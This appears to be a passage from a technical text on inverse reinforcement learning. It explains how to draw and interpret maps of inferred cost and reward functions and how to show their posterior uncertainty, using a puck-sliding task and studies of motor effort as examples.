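The answer also depends on the scale of the cost. If effort is force times duration, the mixed difference is not zero, but log effort is log force plus log duration, so two curves on a logarithmic scale show it completely. As with the square root earlier, this change of scale is sure to preserve behaviour only for someone who always picks the best option and knows exactly what each option involves.

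Some surfaces are neither sums nor products of one-variable curves. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) fitted Californian house prices with products of such curves. In the first product, the longitude curve peaked near Los Angeles and San Francisco, and the latitude curve peaked near the Bay Area. Multiplying them predicted high prices wherever a peak longitude met a peak latitude, including places in the inland desert. Plotting the two curves side by side would not show this mistake, and the method needed a second product to lower the desert predictions.

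### How to draw the map

Contours over the parameters β and μ₀, which we used to look for ridges, show which objectives fit the data. A cost map takes one of those objectives and shows what it asks the agent to do. For the puck, we can draw it in five steps:

1. Calculate the cost for a grid of target distances and stopping distances.
2. Leave blank the parts of the grid where the player hardly ever stopped the puck.
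3. For each target distance, subtract the lowest cost in the part that remains.
4. Divide the whole map by a single number that gives the scale a meaning, and use the same colours for every map in the comparison.
5. Draw contours at the same levels on every map, and a line through the best response to each target.

Without subtracting the lowest value of A for each target, the map of A is misleading. Its lowest point is at the origin, and A is 2.25 for both the best slide to a 5-metre target and a slide of 2.37 metres to a 1-metre target. The map gives both the same colour, even though the second slide overshoots by 1.37 metres. After the subtraction, the map shows how much worse each slide is than the best one for the same target. A becomes (r − 0.9s)², and its contours are straight lines parallel to the valley floor.

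The subtraction removes only what the slides could not reveal. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding result for robots that learn from demonstrations by a softmax expert. The demonstrations determine exactly how the expert ranks the actions available in one situation, but any comparison between situations contains an unknown offset. Ji, Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline for each situation before using the result as a training signal. They also warn that an offset that varies between situations can change the best behaviour in a task with several steps, as the airport bonus did for the taxi driver. Anyone who trains a machine on the adjusted numbers should check that the subtraction does not change the best behaviour.

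If the player is a softmax chooser, the temperature is a good unit for the cost scale. Slides on the contours at 1, 2 and 3 units are then 37, 14 and 5 per cent as likely as the best slide. A temperature of 0.18 gives a scatter of 30 centimetres and puts A's contours at 1 and 2 units 42 and 60 centimetres from the valley floor. If the scatter has another source, we can set the cost of a 1-metre miss at a 3-metre target to 1 instead.

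Dividing each column of the map by its own maximum would be a mistake because it removes real differences. The player who judges misses in proportion to the distance has the same valley floor as A, but that player's contours spread apart as the target moves away. For a player who controls the puck exactly and always picks the best slide, the researcher should draw only the valley floor.

A colour scale can hide differences too. In a test world in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the goal square has a reward of 20 and the other squares have rewards between −5 and −2. The researchers normalised the learned reward and compared it with the true one on a colour map, where it identified the goal and squares on the best path. But on an even scale from −5 to 20, the other squares' rewards span only 12 per cent of the colours. Unevenly spaced contours would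 show the differences between these squares better.

We should leave the map blank where there is little data, because the cost plotted there reflects the formula the researcher chose and hardly anything the player did. If a player's scatter is 30 centimetres, about 95 per cent of slides stop within 60 centimetres of the valley floor, so only about four of 90 slides fall outside. A flexible model can be less reliable there than a parabola. *Rank2Reward* (2024) learned a reward for a maze from 20 demonstrations, and one of the reward's two components was spuriously high in places unlike those in the demonstrations. A second component, trained to recognise places like the demonstrated ones, corrected this. We should blank the regions with little data before subtracting the lowest cost, because a falsely low value there would shift the whole column.

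Changing the data or smoothing the map can make it easier to read, but the caption should mention it. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) spread the start and goal positions evenly over a maze, instead of keeping them on whole-number coordinates, to make the maps readable, and found that this did not affect performance. It also smoothed the learned rewards slightly before checking whether the highest point lay within one grid cell of the goal. A smoothed map is good evidence of where the peak is, but not of small features near it.

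Researchers who compare many maps often add a number such as the correlation. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) shows the reward maps that several methods inferred from an animal's behaviour and correlates them with a hand-made map that peaks at the water port and at the animal's home. The proposed method's maps correlated better with the hand-made map than a rival method's did. A correlation is unaffected by differences in level and scale, which is useful here, but it can be high even when the maps predict different behaviour. The adjusted maps of A and B have a correlation of 0.99 over targets from 1 to 5 metres and slides from 0 to 6 metres, yet their best responses differ by 30 centimetres for a target at 5 metres.

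A careful plot cannot correct a wrong behaviour model. For the agent that visited a lamp to see better, the comparison method of Straub and colleagues would have produced a neat valley in the cost function on the lamp's side of the room. The plot also shows only one estimate. A band around the line of best responses, or maps from several posterior draws, would show how much that estimate could vary.

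### A map measured from choices

Unlike the puck maps, which start from a formula, *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, by Konrad Körding and colleagues, measured a map of loss over force and duration without assuming a formula. Five people held the handle of a robot that pushed against their hand. On each trial they felt two pushes, each with its own peak force F and duration T, and then chose which one to feel again. They were told to choose the one that took less effort.

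The experiment used four reference pushes, from 4.5 newtons for 200 milliseconds to 11.2 newtons for 500 milliseconds. For each reference, the computer adjusted a second push, changing its force and duration together in a fixed ratio, until the person chose each push half the time. It did this for six such ratios, with 40 trials for each. The six resulting pushes and the reference all have the same loss, so joining them gives a contour. The four contours took 960 trials per person.

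Contours show which pushes are equally unpleasant but not how much worse the pushes on one contour are than those on the next. To measure that, the researchers had people choose between one reference push and two identical smaller pushes in quick succession. They assumed that two identical pushes have twice the loss of one, so the smaller push had half the reference's loss when people were indifferent between the options. They interpolated between these points on a logarithmic scale to fill in the map.

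The researchers compared the contours with three simple formulas for the loss: force times duration (F × T), squared force times duration (F² × T), and peak force (F). With duration on the x-axis and force on the y-axis, the first two predict contours that fall as the push gets longer, and the third predicts horizontal lines. The measured contours fell at durations below about 150 milliseconds and rose above about 500 milliseconds, where people preferred a 2-second push to a 1-second push of the same force.

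A rising contour rules out every formula in which the loss rises with force and never falls with duration, including the three above. Under any such formula, a longer push on the same contour can't have a greater force. A formula can fit only if a longer push at the same force sometimes has a lower loss.

Körding and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the pushes. Each push spent a fifth of its duration building up and a fifth dying away, so a long push built up slowly and people could brace against it gradually.

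Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, used a task without this complication, in which people moved a handle to a target against a resisting force that built up with their own movement. The equal-effort curves now fell steadily with duration. A movement of 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons seemed as much work as one of at most 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. Under F² × T, 1.65 seconds against 5 newtons is equivalent to 0.51 seconds against 9, so the data roughly fit one of the formulas that failed in the earlier task. The distance moved made no measurable difference.

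Morel and colleagues also compared one movement with two identical ones. If effort were proportional to force, two movements against 9 newtons would match one against 18. If effort grows with the square of force, they should match one against 9√2, or 12.7, newtons, or slightly more if moving against no force also takes effort. Of the two people whose results they show in detail, one was indifferent at 12 newtons and the other at 14. Across all participants, the best estimate of the exponent was 2, with a 95 per cent range from 1.56 to 2.48.

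The earlier study had found that loss grew roughly as (F × T)^1.1, which looks like a much weaker effect of force. But it compared double with single pushes only along a line where force and duration grow in proportion. On that line, (F × T)^1.1 and F² × T^0.2 are proportional, so the two formulas fit equally well, the same weakness as in the puck curve at 2 metres. Morel and colleagues could tell them apart because they varied the force and kept the duration constant.

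### Three or more variables

In the first force experiment, a third variable, how fast the push built up, changed whenever the duration did. The map over force and duration was correct for those pushes, but it could not show that the slow build-up made long pushes bearable. A map over two variables can therefore mislead in the same way as a curve over one.

Suppose the third variable is the puck's weight m and the cost is (r − s)² + (m/9)r². At m = 1 this is a constant multiple of A. The slope of the valley is 0.9 at m = 1, 0.82 at m = 2 and 0.75 at m = 3. Averaging the cost over the three weights gives the map for m = 2, which predicts slides that are too short for the light puck and too long for the heavy one. Three maps side by side, with the same colour scale and contour levels, show the valley tilting as the puck gets heavier.

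Averaging can also remove an effect completely. Liu and Hiabu simulated an outcome equal to x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) plus noise, where x₃ has an average of −1. The product averages to zero over x₃ for every x₁ and x₂, so a map of those two variables is flat. For every model they fitted to 100,000 samples, the averaged curve for x₁ was also close to zero, although x₁ has a strong effect. A map of x₁ and x₃ would show the effect, but for some costs no map of two variables does. If the cost is xyz and each variable is uniform from −1 to 1, averaging over any one variable gives a flat map of the other two.

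To catch such cases, we can calculate the mixed difference in x and y at two values of z. For the cost xyz, with x and y each set to 1 and −1, this difference is 4 when z is 1 and −4 when z is −1. If the mixed difference doesn't change with z, the map of x and y has the same shape at every z, apart from terms that depend on x alone or on y alone. If it does change, the researcher should show maps at several values of z. The choice of values matters because a map of xyz is flat at z = 0.

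With more than two variables, a grid of plots gives an overview. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) presents layouts that combine plots of single variables with plots of pairs. The pair plots show which variables are strongly correlated, and so which combinations of values rarely occur. Each plot fixes the other variables or averages over them, so the researcher should use the grid to choose which pairs to map at several fixed values of the remaining variables.

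### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

When actions change the next situation, subtracting the lowest cost in each column may not fully clean up a map, because the reward may also contain potential shaping. For example, suppose one goal square in a grid has a reward of 1, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step towards the goal then earns 1.2 from three squares away and 1.9 from ten, while a step away from three squares earns −0.6. The agent is still only trying to reach the goal, but the plot now has colour everywhere.

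Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose removing the shaping before plotting. Their method searches all potentials for the one that makes the shaped reward easiest to read, measured by either sparsity or smoothness. For sparsity, meaning that most rewards are near zero, it minimises the average size of the reward or the average of log(1 + size). For smoothness, it minimises the average change in reward from one step to the next. The method only has to evaluate the learned reward, so it works however that reward was learned.

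In the two-state world, the sparsity rule turns the deposit scheme into zeros, which leaves the map empty. An agent that had the deposit scheme would get the same map, so an empty map does not prove the agent has no preferences.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid. They drew each square with a circle for the reward of staying and four triangles for the rewards of leaving in each direction. They disguised a simple reward for reaching a goal in three ways, using a potential based on distance, the opposite potential and a random one. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also recovered a reward that favours a diagonal path to the goal, which is harder because that reward is not sparse.

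Learned rewards were much harder to clean up. The researchers trained reward models on simulated data in the same grids, some from demonstrations using the adversarial method discussed earlier and others from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the models trained on comparisons, but they still looked very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

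The second test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It has infinitely many possible moves, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during five runs by an expert. They trained one model on comparisons based on the true reward and another on comparisons based on a shaped version, to imitate people who reward progress as well as success. Preprocessing made both plots simpler, especially the shaped one, but noise remained.

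They also tried the method on shaped versions of the true reward in the same problem, without any learning. It recovered the noise-free curves exactly, up to a constant, for two simple potentials, and produced much simpler curves for a complicated one. So the noise that remains in plots of the learned rewards is probably real error in those rewards.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) found the same limit when measuring how far apart two rewards are. Measures of this kind first remove shaping from both rewards. In a 20 by 20 grid, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to a shaped reward. With a little noise, their own measure still showed that the rewards were nearly equivalent. With severe noise, none of the measures did better than comparing the raw rewards.

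Some researchers use a stricter rule than Jenner and Gleave's to find the simplest equivalent reward, which can be impractical to compute. *STARC* (2023) tested hundreds of ways to measure the difference between rewards, most of which remove shaping, fix the scale and then calculate a distance. It left out the versions that find the smallest equivalent reward because they required too much computation.

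If the reward depends on too many variables to plot, examples can replace the plot. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same situation, with the average reward of each. If a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves towards the next lane gets 2, the user can guess that the reward penalises swerving. The paper tests such pairs on a reward learned in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network, used in place of a human reader, learned from the pairs to predict the reward of new behaviour better, though not perfectly. The test doesn't show that people would learn as much.

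Shaping can also distort these examples. Two stretches of behaviour that end in different places include different potentials, which would cancel only if the behaviour continued. Removing the shaping first, as Jenner and Gleave do, would prevent this.

Another approach is to learn a reward that people can read without a plot. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) builds a tree of simple rules from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. A person can read or draw the tree and use it to find errors in the agent's training. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains such trees with the methods used for neural networks. Agents trained on these rewards often did about as well as those trained on neural network rewards. Like any other reward, a tree can contain shaping, so a readable rule may not describe the agent's goal.

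## Show how uncertain the inferred cost function is

A map or a tree shows one inferred cost function, usually the best fit, but others may fit almost as well. A researcher who has sampled from the posterior already has many of them, because each draw sets every parameter and so defines a whole cost function. A figure has to show how these functions differ without showing differences that don't matter.

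### Clean each draw before summarising

Suppose the draws for a target at 2 metres all have the form c(r − 1.8)² + k, with c between 0.5 and 2 and k between 0 and 1. Every draw has its lowest point at a stopping distance of 1.8 metres, so we know exactly which slide the player prefers. But the cost ranges from 0.125 to 1.5 at 1.3 metres, and from 0 to 1 even at 1.8 metres. A band drawn around these curves is wide everywhere, so a reader would wrongly conclude that we know little about the player.

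The spread comes from the scale c and the constant k, which don't affect an optimal player's choice. To remove them, we subtract each draw's lowest cost from that draw, then divide by what remains at a chosen miss, such as half a metre. Every draw then becomes 4(r − 1.8)², and the band disappears. If we compute the band first and rescale it afterwards, it stays wide.

The behaviour model determines what we should remove from each draw. For a softmax player with the temperature fixed at 1, the slides would scatter by 1 metre if c were 0.5 and by half a metre if c were 2. We can therefore learn about c from the slides, and a spread in c is real uncertainty about how particular the player is. Here we should subtract the constant, keep the scale and label the axis in units of temperature. In tasks with several steps we must also remove potential shaping, using the same rule for every draw.

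The width of the uncertainty band depends on the reference we choose. If we subtract the cost of one fixed slide instead of each draw's lowest cost, every curve passes through zero at that slide. The band has no width there, as though we were certain of that slide's cost. Dividing by the cost of a fixed slide has the same effect, so we should mark the reference in the figure.

### A mean that no candidate shares

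Suppose the posterior has two peaks, and β, the weight on accuracy, is 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability. For a target at 2 metres, the cleaned costs are (r − 1.2)² and (r − 2)². Their mean is

(r − 1.6)² + 0.16

which is lowest at 1.6 metres. Neither candidate prefers that slide, since one wants 1.2 metres and the other 2.

The band from the lower to the higher cost is just as misleading. Both candidates have a cost of 0.16 at 1.6 metres, so the band has no width at the mean curve's minimum, and a reader would think the cost is best determined there. The band also contains a horizontal line at 0.16 from 0.8 to 2.4 metres, which would describe a player who doesn't care where in that range the puck stops, although neither candidate is consistent with such a player.

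The table lists what common displays would show for these two candidates.

| Display | What appears at a 2-metre target | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curve | One valley, lowest at 1.6 m | Both real valleys |
| Band from lower to higher cost | No width at 1.6 m, wide at 1.2 m and 2 m | Which points belong to the same curve |
| Overlaid draws | Two valleys, at 1.2 m and 2 m | How probable each is, once lines lie on top of one another |
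| Animated draws | A valley that jumps between 1.2 m and 2 m | The overall range, unless the reader remembers it |
| Mean and standard deviation | The mean curve, with a deviation of 0 at 1.6 m and 0.32 at 1.2 m and 2 m | That costs at different slides vary together |
| Probability that a slide costs more than 1.6 m | 50 per cent for every other slide from 0.8 m to 2.4 m | How much more it costs |

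### Two kinds of band

A pointwise 95 per cent band contains 95 per cent of the draws at each stopping distance. It usually contains fewer than 95 per cent of the whole curves, because a curve inside the band at one distance may leave it at another. If the costs at ten distances varied independently, about 60 per cent of curves (0.95¹⁰) would stay inside at all ten.

A simultaneous band contains 95 per cent of the sampled curves along their whole length. To plot one, we find each sampled curve's largest deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations at that point, and take the 95th percentile of these values. The band extends that many standard deviations on each side of the mean. In the example with ten independent distances, the multiple is about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96. If a single parameter only raises or lowers the whole curve, the simultaneous and pointwise bands coincide.

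Either band is worth drawing only if the posterior behind it is right. We can check this as in a recovery test, by simulating agents with known rewards and counting how often the intervals contain the truth. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for 100 random 8 by 8 grids with five short demonstrations each. It compares a new fast approximation with the slower but accurate sampler from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and an earlier fast method called AVRIL. The 90 per cent intervals contained a square's true reward 90 per cent of the time with the new approximation and 89 per cent with the sampler, but only 52 per cent with AVRIL.

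AVRIL's intervals also depended so heavily on one software setting that a figure of them would mainly have shown the effect of that setting. In a 3 by 3 grid, raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the uncertainty almost to zero for eight of the nine squares, and lowering it to 0.1 more or less returned the researcher's prior.

The approximation of Bajgar and colleagues is also limited, because it describes the uncertainty with a bell curve. In the small grid, sampling showed that many of the true distributions were lopsided. A bell curve still roughly matched their centres and widths, but it could not have represented a posterior with two peaks like the one for β.

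### Overlaid and animated draws

Plotting 20 to 50 draws as thin lines shows each curve whole, so a reader can see that the valley lies at 1.2 metres or at 2 and never between them. But small samples can miss rare possibilities. A type of curve with a probability of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing among 20 draws. With hundreds of lines, the middle of the plot turns solid and the reader can't judge how many lie there. Drawing thin lines over a pale band shows both the shapes of individual curves and the overall spread.

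An animation that shows one draw per frame suits questions about two or more quantities at once, because the reader can count the frames in which one slide costs more than another. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering* (2015), Hullman, Resnick and Adar compared such animations with two static displays. People who saw the animations judged plots of two and three quantities much more accurately. On most questions about a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three displays. The study plotted separate quantities, not cost curves, so the result may not carry over fully.

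Counting frames is imprecise. If one slide has the higher cost in half the draws, a reader who watches 50 frames will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The animation should jump from draw to draw, because if the software interpolates between them, the frames in between will show a valley near 1.6 metres that isn't in any draw.

### Maps of the spread

A cost over target distance and stopping distance is usually displayed as two maps, one of the mean and one of the standard deviation. The standard deviation map can't show that the costs of two slides rise and fall together, so it can make their order look more uncertain than it is. For example, take the puck player from the experiment with two levels of light, for whom β was 0.90 ± 0.04. For a clearly visible target at 4 metres, the cleaned cost is 0.39 ± 0.20 for stopping at 3 metres and 0.67 ± 0.26 for stopping at 2.8 metres.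 These ranges overlap, but stopping at 2.8 metres has the lower cost only if β is below 0.725, which is more than four standard deviations below its estimate.

A map of probabilities shows how uncertain the inferred cost function is. For each point, we compute the share of draws in which that slide costs more than a reference slide to the same target. We don't need to remove differences in scale or constant between draws first, because they don't change which slide costs more within a draw. In this example, a slide of 2.8 metres costs more than one of 3 metres in almost every draw, and a slide of 3.6 metres costs more than a perfect hit in about 11 per cent of them.

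The map doesn't show how much the costs differ. If we knew β exactly, it would show a 100 per cent probability that missing the best slide by 2 centimetres costs more than missing it by 1, although the costs differ by only 0.0003. We can instead map the probability that one slide costs more than another by a margin that matters, but that margin needs a unit, so the cleaning is necessary again.

We can also plot one contour level for many draws on the same map. For the puck, the contour at 0.09 is a pair of lines 30 centimetres either side of the valley floor. The lines for β = 0.86 and β = 0.94 are 8 centimetres apart at a 1-metre target and 40 centimetres apart at a 5-metre target, so the reader can see that the uncertainty grows with distance. The choice of level matters because the cost is nearly flat around its lowest point. An error of 0.01 in the cost can shift a contour by 10 centimetres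 at the valley floor but by only half a centimetre at a cost of 1, so contours near the floor vary widely even when the draws nearly agree.

Whichever map we use, the caption has to state whether it shows variation in the reward itself or the researcher's uncertainty about the reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the mean and variance of the inferred reward on a 5 by 5 grid with two goals. One goal gives a fixed reward, and the other gives a random reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A risk-averse agent chose the fixed reward in nine of ten runs. The inferred variance was correctly high at the random goal, because the reward there does vary, and it would remain high even if the researcher knew the reward distribution perfectly. In a posterior map, which can look the same, high variance means that the researcher should collect more data.

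### The bands in the puck study

Straub and colleagues also show uncertainty in the cost curves they drew for three participants. A thick curve shows the cost at the average of the inferred parameters, and a light band shows the bounds of the 94 per cent intervals. They describe the drawings as qualitative, and the drawings work well for showing the general shape of a cost.

Some features of bands like these come from the formula and not from the participant. In the squared cost that treats overshoots and undershoots differently, a perfect hit has zero cost for any asymmetry α, so the band has no width at the target. Suppose α lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The cost then ranges from 0.30 to 0.40 half a metre beyond the target, and from 0.10 to 0.20 half a metre short of it. Every curve in the band is lowest at the target, but because pucks scatter, players with different values of α would aim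 short of it by different amounts. The band doesn't show this difference in aim, which readers are most likely to care about.

The cost with squared effort, β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r², also has a fixed point, at half the target distance, where it equals s²/4 for every β. A band drawn from this formula therefore has zero width at 2 metres for a 4-metre target. Subtracting each draw's lowest cost removes this narrowing.

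A band around the cost also doesn't show what the player believes. Straub and colleagues plot the inferred centre of the player's prior, μ₀, in a separate panel. But the cost and μ₀ are correlated across draws, because a player who minds effort less would produce the same slides only if they expected nearer targets. We can show this correlation by colouring each draw's cost curve by its value of μ₀.

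### Seven forms of cost

A band shows the uncertainty within one formula, and the formula may be wrong. The seven that Straub and colleagues fitted to each participant were:

- absolute error
- squared error
- an inverted bell curve, under which all large misses cost about the same
- absolute error plus squared effort
- squared error plus squared effort
- squared error with different weights for overshoots and undershoots
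- Linex, which rises steeply on one side of the target and almost in a straight line on the other

Each formula's score measures how probable the formula made trials it had not been fitted to, estimated from the posterior draws without refitting. The scores' standard errors show whether one formula's lead over another is large relative to the uncertainty.

| Task | Targets | Comparison of the seven costs | Inferred centre of the prior |
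|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing bean bags | 0.9 to 3.4 m | Slight advantage for the asymmetric squared error | Close to the true average |
| Sliding a puck | 1 to 5 m | Inconclusive | Very uncertain |
| Producing a force | 10 to 160 newtons | Absolute error plus squared effort best, Linex worst | Very different under different costs |

Each row describes a single participant, so the table does not show which cost function people use in general. The force task is the best reason to show several cost functions together. A researcher who fitted only one would have reported a single value for μ₀ with one interval, and another researcher who fitted a different one could have reported a quite different value from the same data. Straub and colleagues plot μ₀ and its interval separately for each cost function, beside the scores, so that readers can see whether the conclusion holds under a different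 cost function.

Cost curves of different forms need a common unit to be plotted together. The table sets the cost of a half-metre miss to 1 in each form, and the inverted bell curve has a width of half a metre.

| Miss | Squared error | Absolute error | Inverted bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 m | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 m | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |

Once we fix the unit, squared error has no free parameters, so its uncertainty band has no width. But the three forms differ by a factor of six for a 2-metre miss. Most of a careful player's slides miss by much less than that, so the forms disagree most where there is the least data.

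We can also combine the forms in one plot, commonly by drawing from each in proportion to the exponential of its score. Two forms whose scores differ by 1 then get 73 and 27 per cent of the lines, and a difference of 4 gives 98 and 2 per cent. If the difference is 1 with a standard error of 3, the leading form's share could reasonably be anything from 12 to 98 per cent, and a plot with exact shares would hide that uncertainty. For data like the puck participant's, it is more honest to draw every form that the comparison cannot exclude, each in its own colour. We should not average curves of different colours, for the same reason that we should not average β = 0.6 and β = 1.

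### From costs to best actions

Very different cost functions can produce nearly the same behaviour. If a player has no motor noise and relies equally on sight and on a prior of width 0.2, the puck's formula gives aims under squared and absolute error that differ by only about 1 per cent. Yet the two functions' costs for a 2-metre miss differ by a factor of four.

So we should also plot what the agent would do. For each draw, we compute the best response to every target and plot the spread of these responses. Rescaling a cost function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the best response, so the draws need no cleaning first. For the player with β = 0.90 ± 0.04, who sees the targets clearly, the best slide is 0.9 ± 0.04 metres for a target at 1 metre and 3.6 ± 0.16 metres for one at 4 metres. If the draws form two peaks, we should show the individual responses as dots or a histogram,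 because a summary of 1.6 ± 0.4 metres would again be centred on a slide that neither candidate prefers.

The spread of best actions does not show how large the loss from a wrong choice would be. Suppose someone must slide the puck for the player, and β is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The loss is the extra cost compared with the player's own best slide.

| Slide to a 2-metre target | Loss if β = 0.6 | Loss if β = 1.0 | Average loss |
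|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.6 m | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 m | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |

The 1.6-metre slide has the smallest average loss and the smallest worst-case loss. The mean cost function is therefore a good guide for a helper who has to act without knowing which candidate is true, even though it describes the player poorly.

But the compromise depends on the unit of cost. Multiplying every cost in the first candidate by four wouldn't change the behaviour it predicts, but would move the best compromise to 1.36 metres. The scale we called harmless therefore matters when we average losses over draws. If the player always picks the best slide, behaviour can't determine the scale, so we have to fix it by convention or by other evidence, such as a price.

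### Bounds on the loss

The same calculation works for whole policies. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a machine that has learned from demonstrations might lose, judged by the demonstrator's objective. Their example is a hospital robot that has watched people lift patients out of bed. If the possible loss is too large, the robot should ask for more demonstrations before it handles a patient.

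Their method takes a high percentile of a policy's losses over the whole task, using many posterior draws. The question-asking robot of Brown and colleagues later did the same for each state. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 to fix the scale. A finite number of draws gives only an estimate of the percentile, so the method uses a slightly higher loss from the sorted list. With 1,000 draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence.

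Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. The bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The true loss was below the bound in 98 per cent of cases. An older bound, which holds whatever the reward is, averaged 143 with one demonstration, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. Lowering it to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations.

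A second test used a driving simulator and three policies. One avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored the traffic, and one tried to hit other cars. The researchers gave the method one 100-step demonstration of safe driving. They compared its bounds with a worst-case bound that depends only on how often a policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, such as a lane or a collision.

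| Policy | Collisions | Bound from posterior draws | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores traffic | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior draws ranked the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a driver who stayed on the right had very different lane positions from the demonstration. Collisions are rarer than differences in lane position, so they affected the bound less. Because the demonstrator consistently avoided other cars, the posterior gave little probability to rewards that put lane position above safety.

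The accuracy of these bounds depends on the behaviour model. Brown and Niekum also tested demonstrators who took a random action 20 per cent of the time. Assuming that these demonstrators were nearly perfect gave narrower bounds that were often too low. Assuming that they were less reliable gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. A figure of losses should therefore show the bound for several assumed temperatures, unless the researcher has measured the temperature separately.

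### A route through an unknown tile

In a small grid, Bajgar and colleagues gave a learner almost exact knowledge of every reward except that of one tile, for which the prior had mean −1 and standard deviation 10. The learner saw one demonstration, which was consistent with both crossing the tile and avoiding it. It then had to get from the corner below the tile to a goal in the corner above.

Under the posterior mean, the route through the tile was worth 8.0 and the route around it 5.2, so the learner went through. The researchers then subtracted two standard deviations from each reward. This lowered the value of the route through the tile to 2.7, and the learner went around.

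Subtracting two standard deviations is a convention, so readers need to know where the decision changes. The value of the way round is almost certain, while the other route's value falls by about 2.65 for each standard deviation subtracted, so the routes are equally good at about one standard deviation. A plot of both values against the number of standard deviations subtracted would show readers who consider one standard deviation cautious enough that the two routes are nearly equal.

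Subtracting from every tile at once assumes that everything uncertain turns out badly together. One can instead evaluate a policy under each whole draw and maximise its average over the worst 10 per cent of draws. Bajgar and colleagues compared this cautious method with maximising the average over all draws in their 100 random grids, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. With the accurate sampler, the cautious method raised the average over the worst 10 per cent of draws from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average over all draws from 112.1 to 107.7. With the fast approximation, it raised the average over the worst draws only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the overall average from 106.4 to 89.6. An approximation can therefore be good enough for choosing the policy that does best on average but still describe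 the extremes poorly, and cautious decisions depend on those extremes.

### A single number for the spread

With many draws over many variables, no plot may be practical, and a researcher may want one number for how far apart the draws are. The ordinary difference between two rewards won't do, because it grows with the scale and with shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) by

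R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. If shaping raises the potential of a state s, it lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. It lowers the average reward for leaving s by that amount too, and the formula subtracts this average, so the change cancels. The other terms deal with the potential of s′ and with constants.

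The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

In a one-step task, the formula subtracts the average cost for each target. For targets from 1 to 5 metres and slides from 0 to 6 metres, all equally likely, the players with β = 0.6 and β = 1.0 are 0.43 apart. The costs A and B from the previous section are only 0.05 apart, so two costs can be close together, or highly correlated, and still lead to a real difference in behaviour.

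To summarise a posterior, we can compute the distance between many pairs of draws and report the median and the 95th percentile, or show all pairs in a heat map, where two groups of draws would appear as two blocks. Gleave and colleagues suggest using such distances to cluster rewards learned by different methods, and think larger clusters are more likely to be right. That holds only if the methods are based on different assumptions, because methods with the same wrong behaviour model will learn similar rewards.

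Gleave and colleagues compared reward functions in a 3 by 3 grid. Two that looked quite different on a heat map had a distance of 0, because one was a shaped and rescaled copy of the other. Two others had a distance of 0.27 although they led to the same best path. They differed in how they treated a cliff edge, which affects the best path only if the agent can slip, so watching an agent that never slips would not have revealed the difference.

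They also prove that a small distance limits the loss from using one reward's best policy under the other, even if the effects of actions change. The limit is loose in practice. With nine states, five actions, even coverage and a discount factor of 0.9, it can be 7,200 times the product of the distance and the typical size of the reward, so even a distance of 0.01 guarantees very little.

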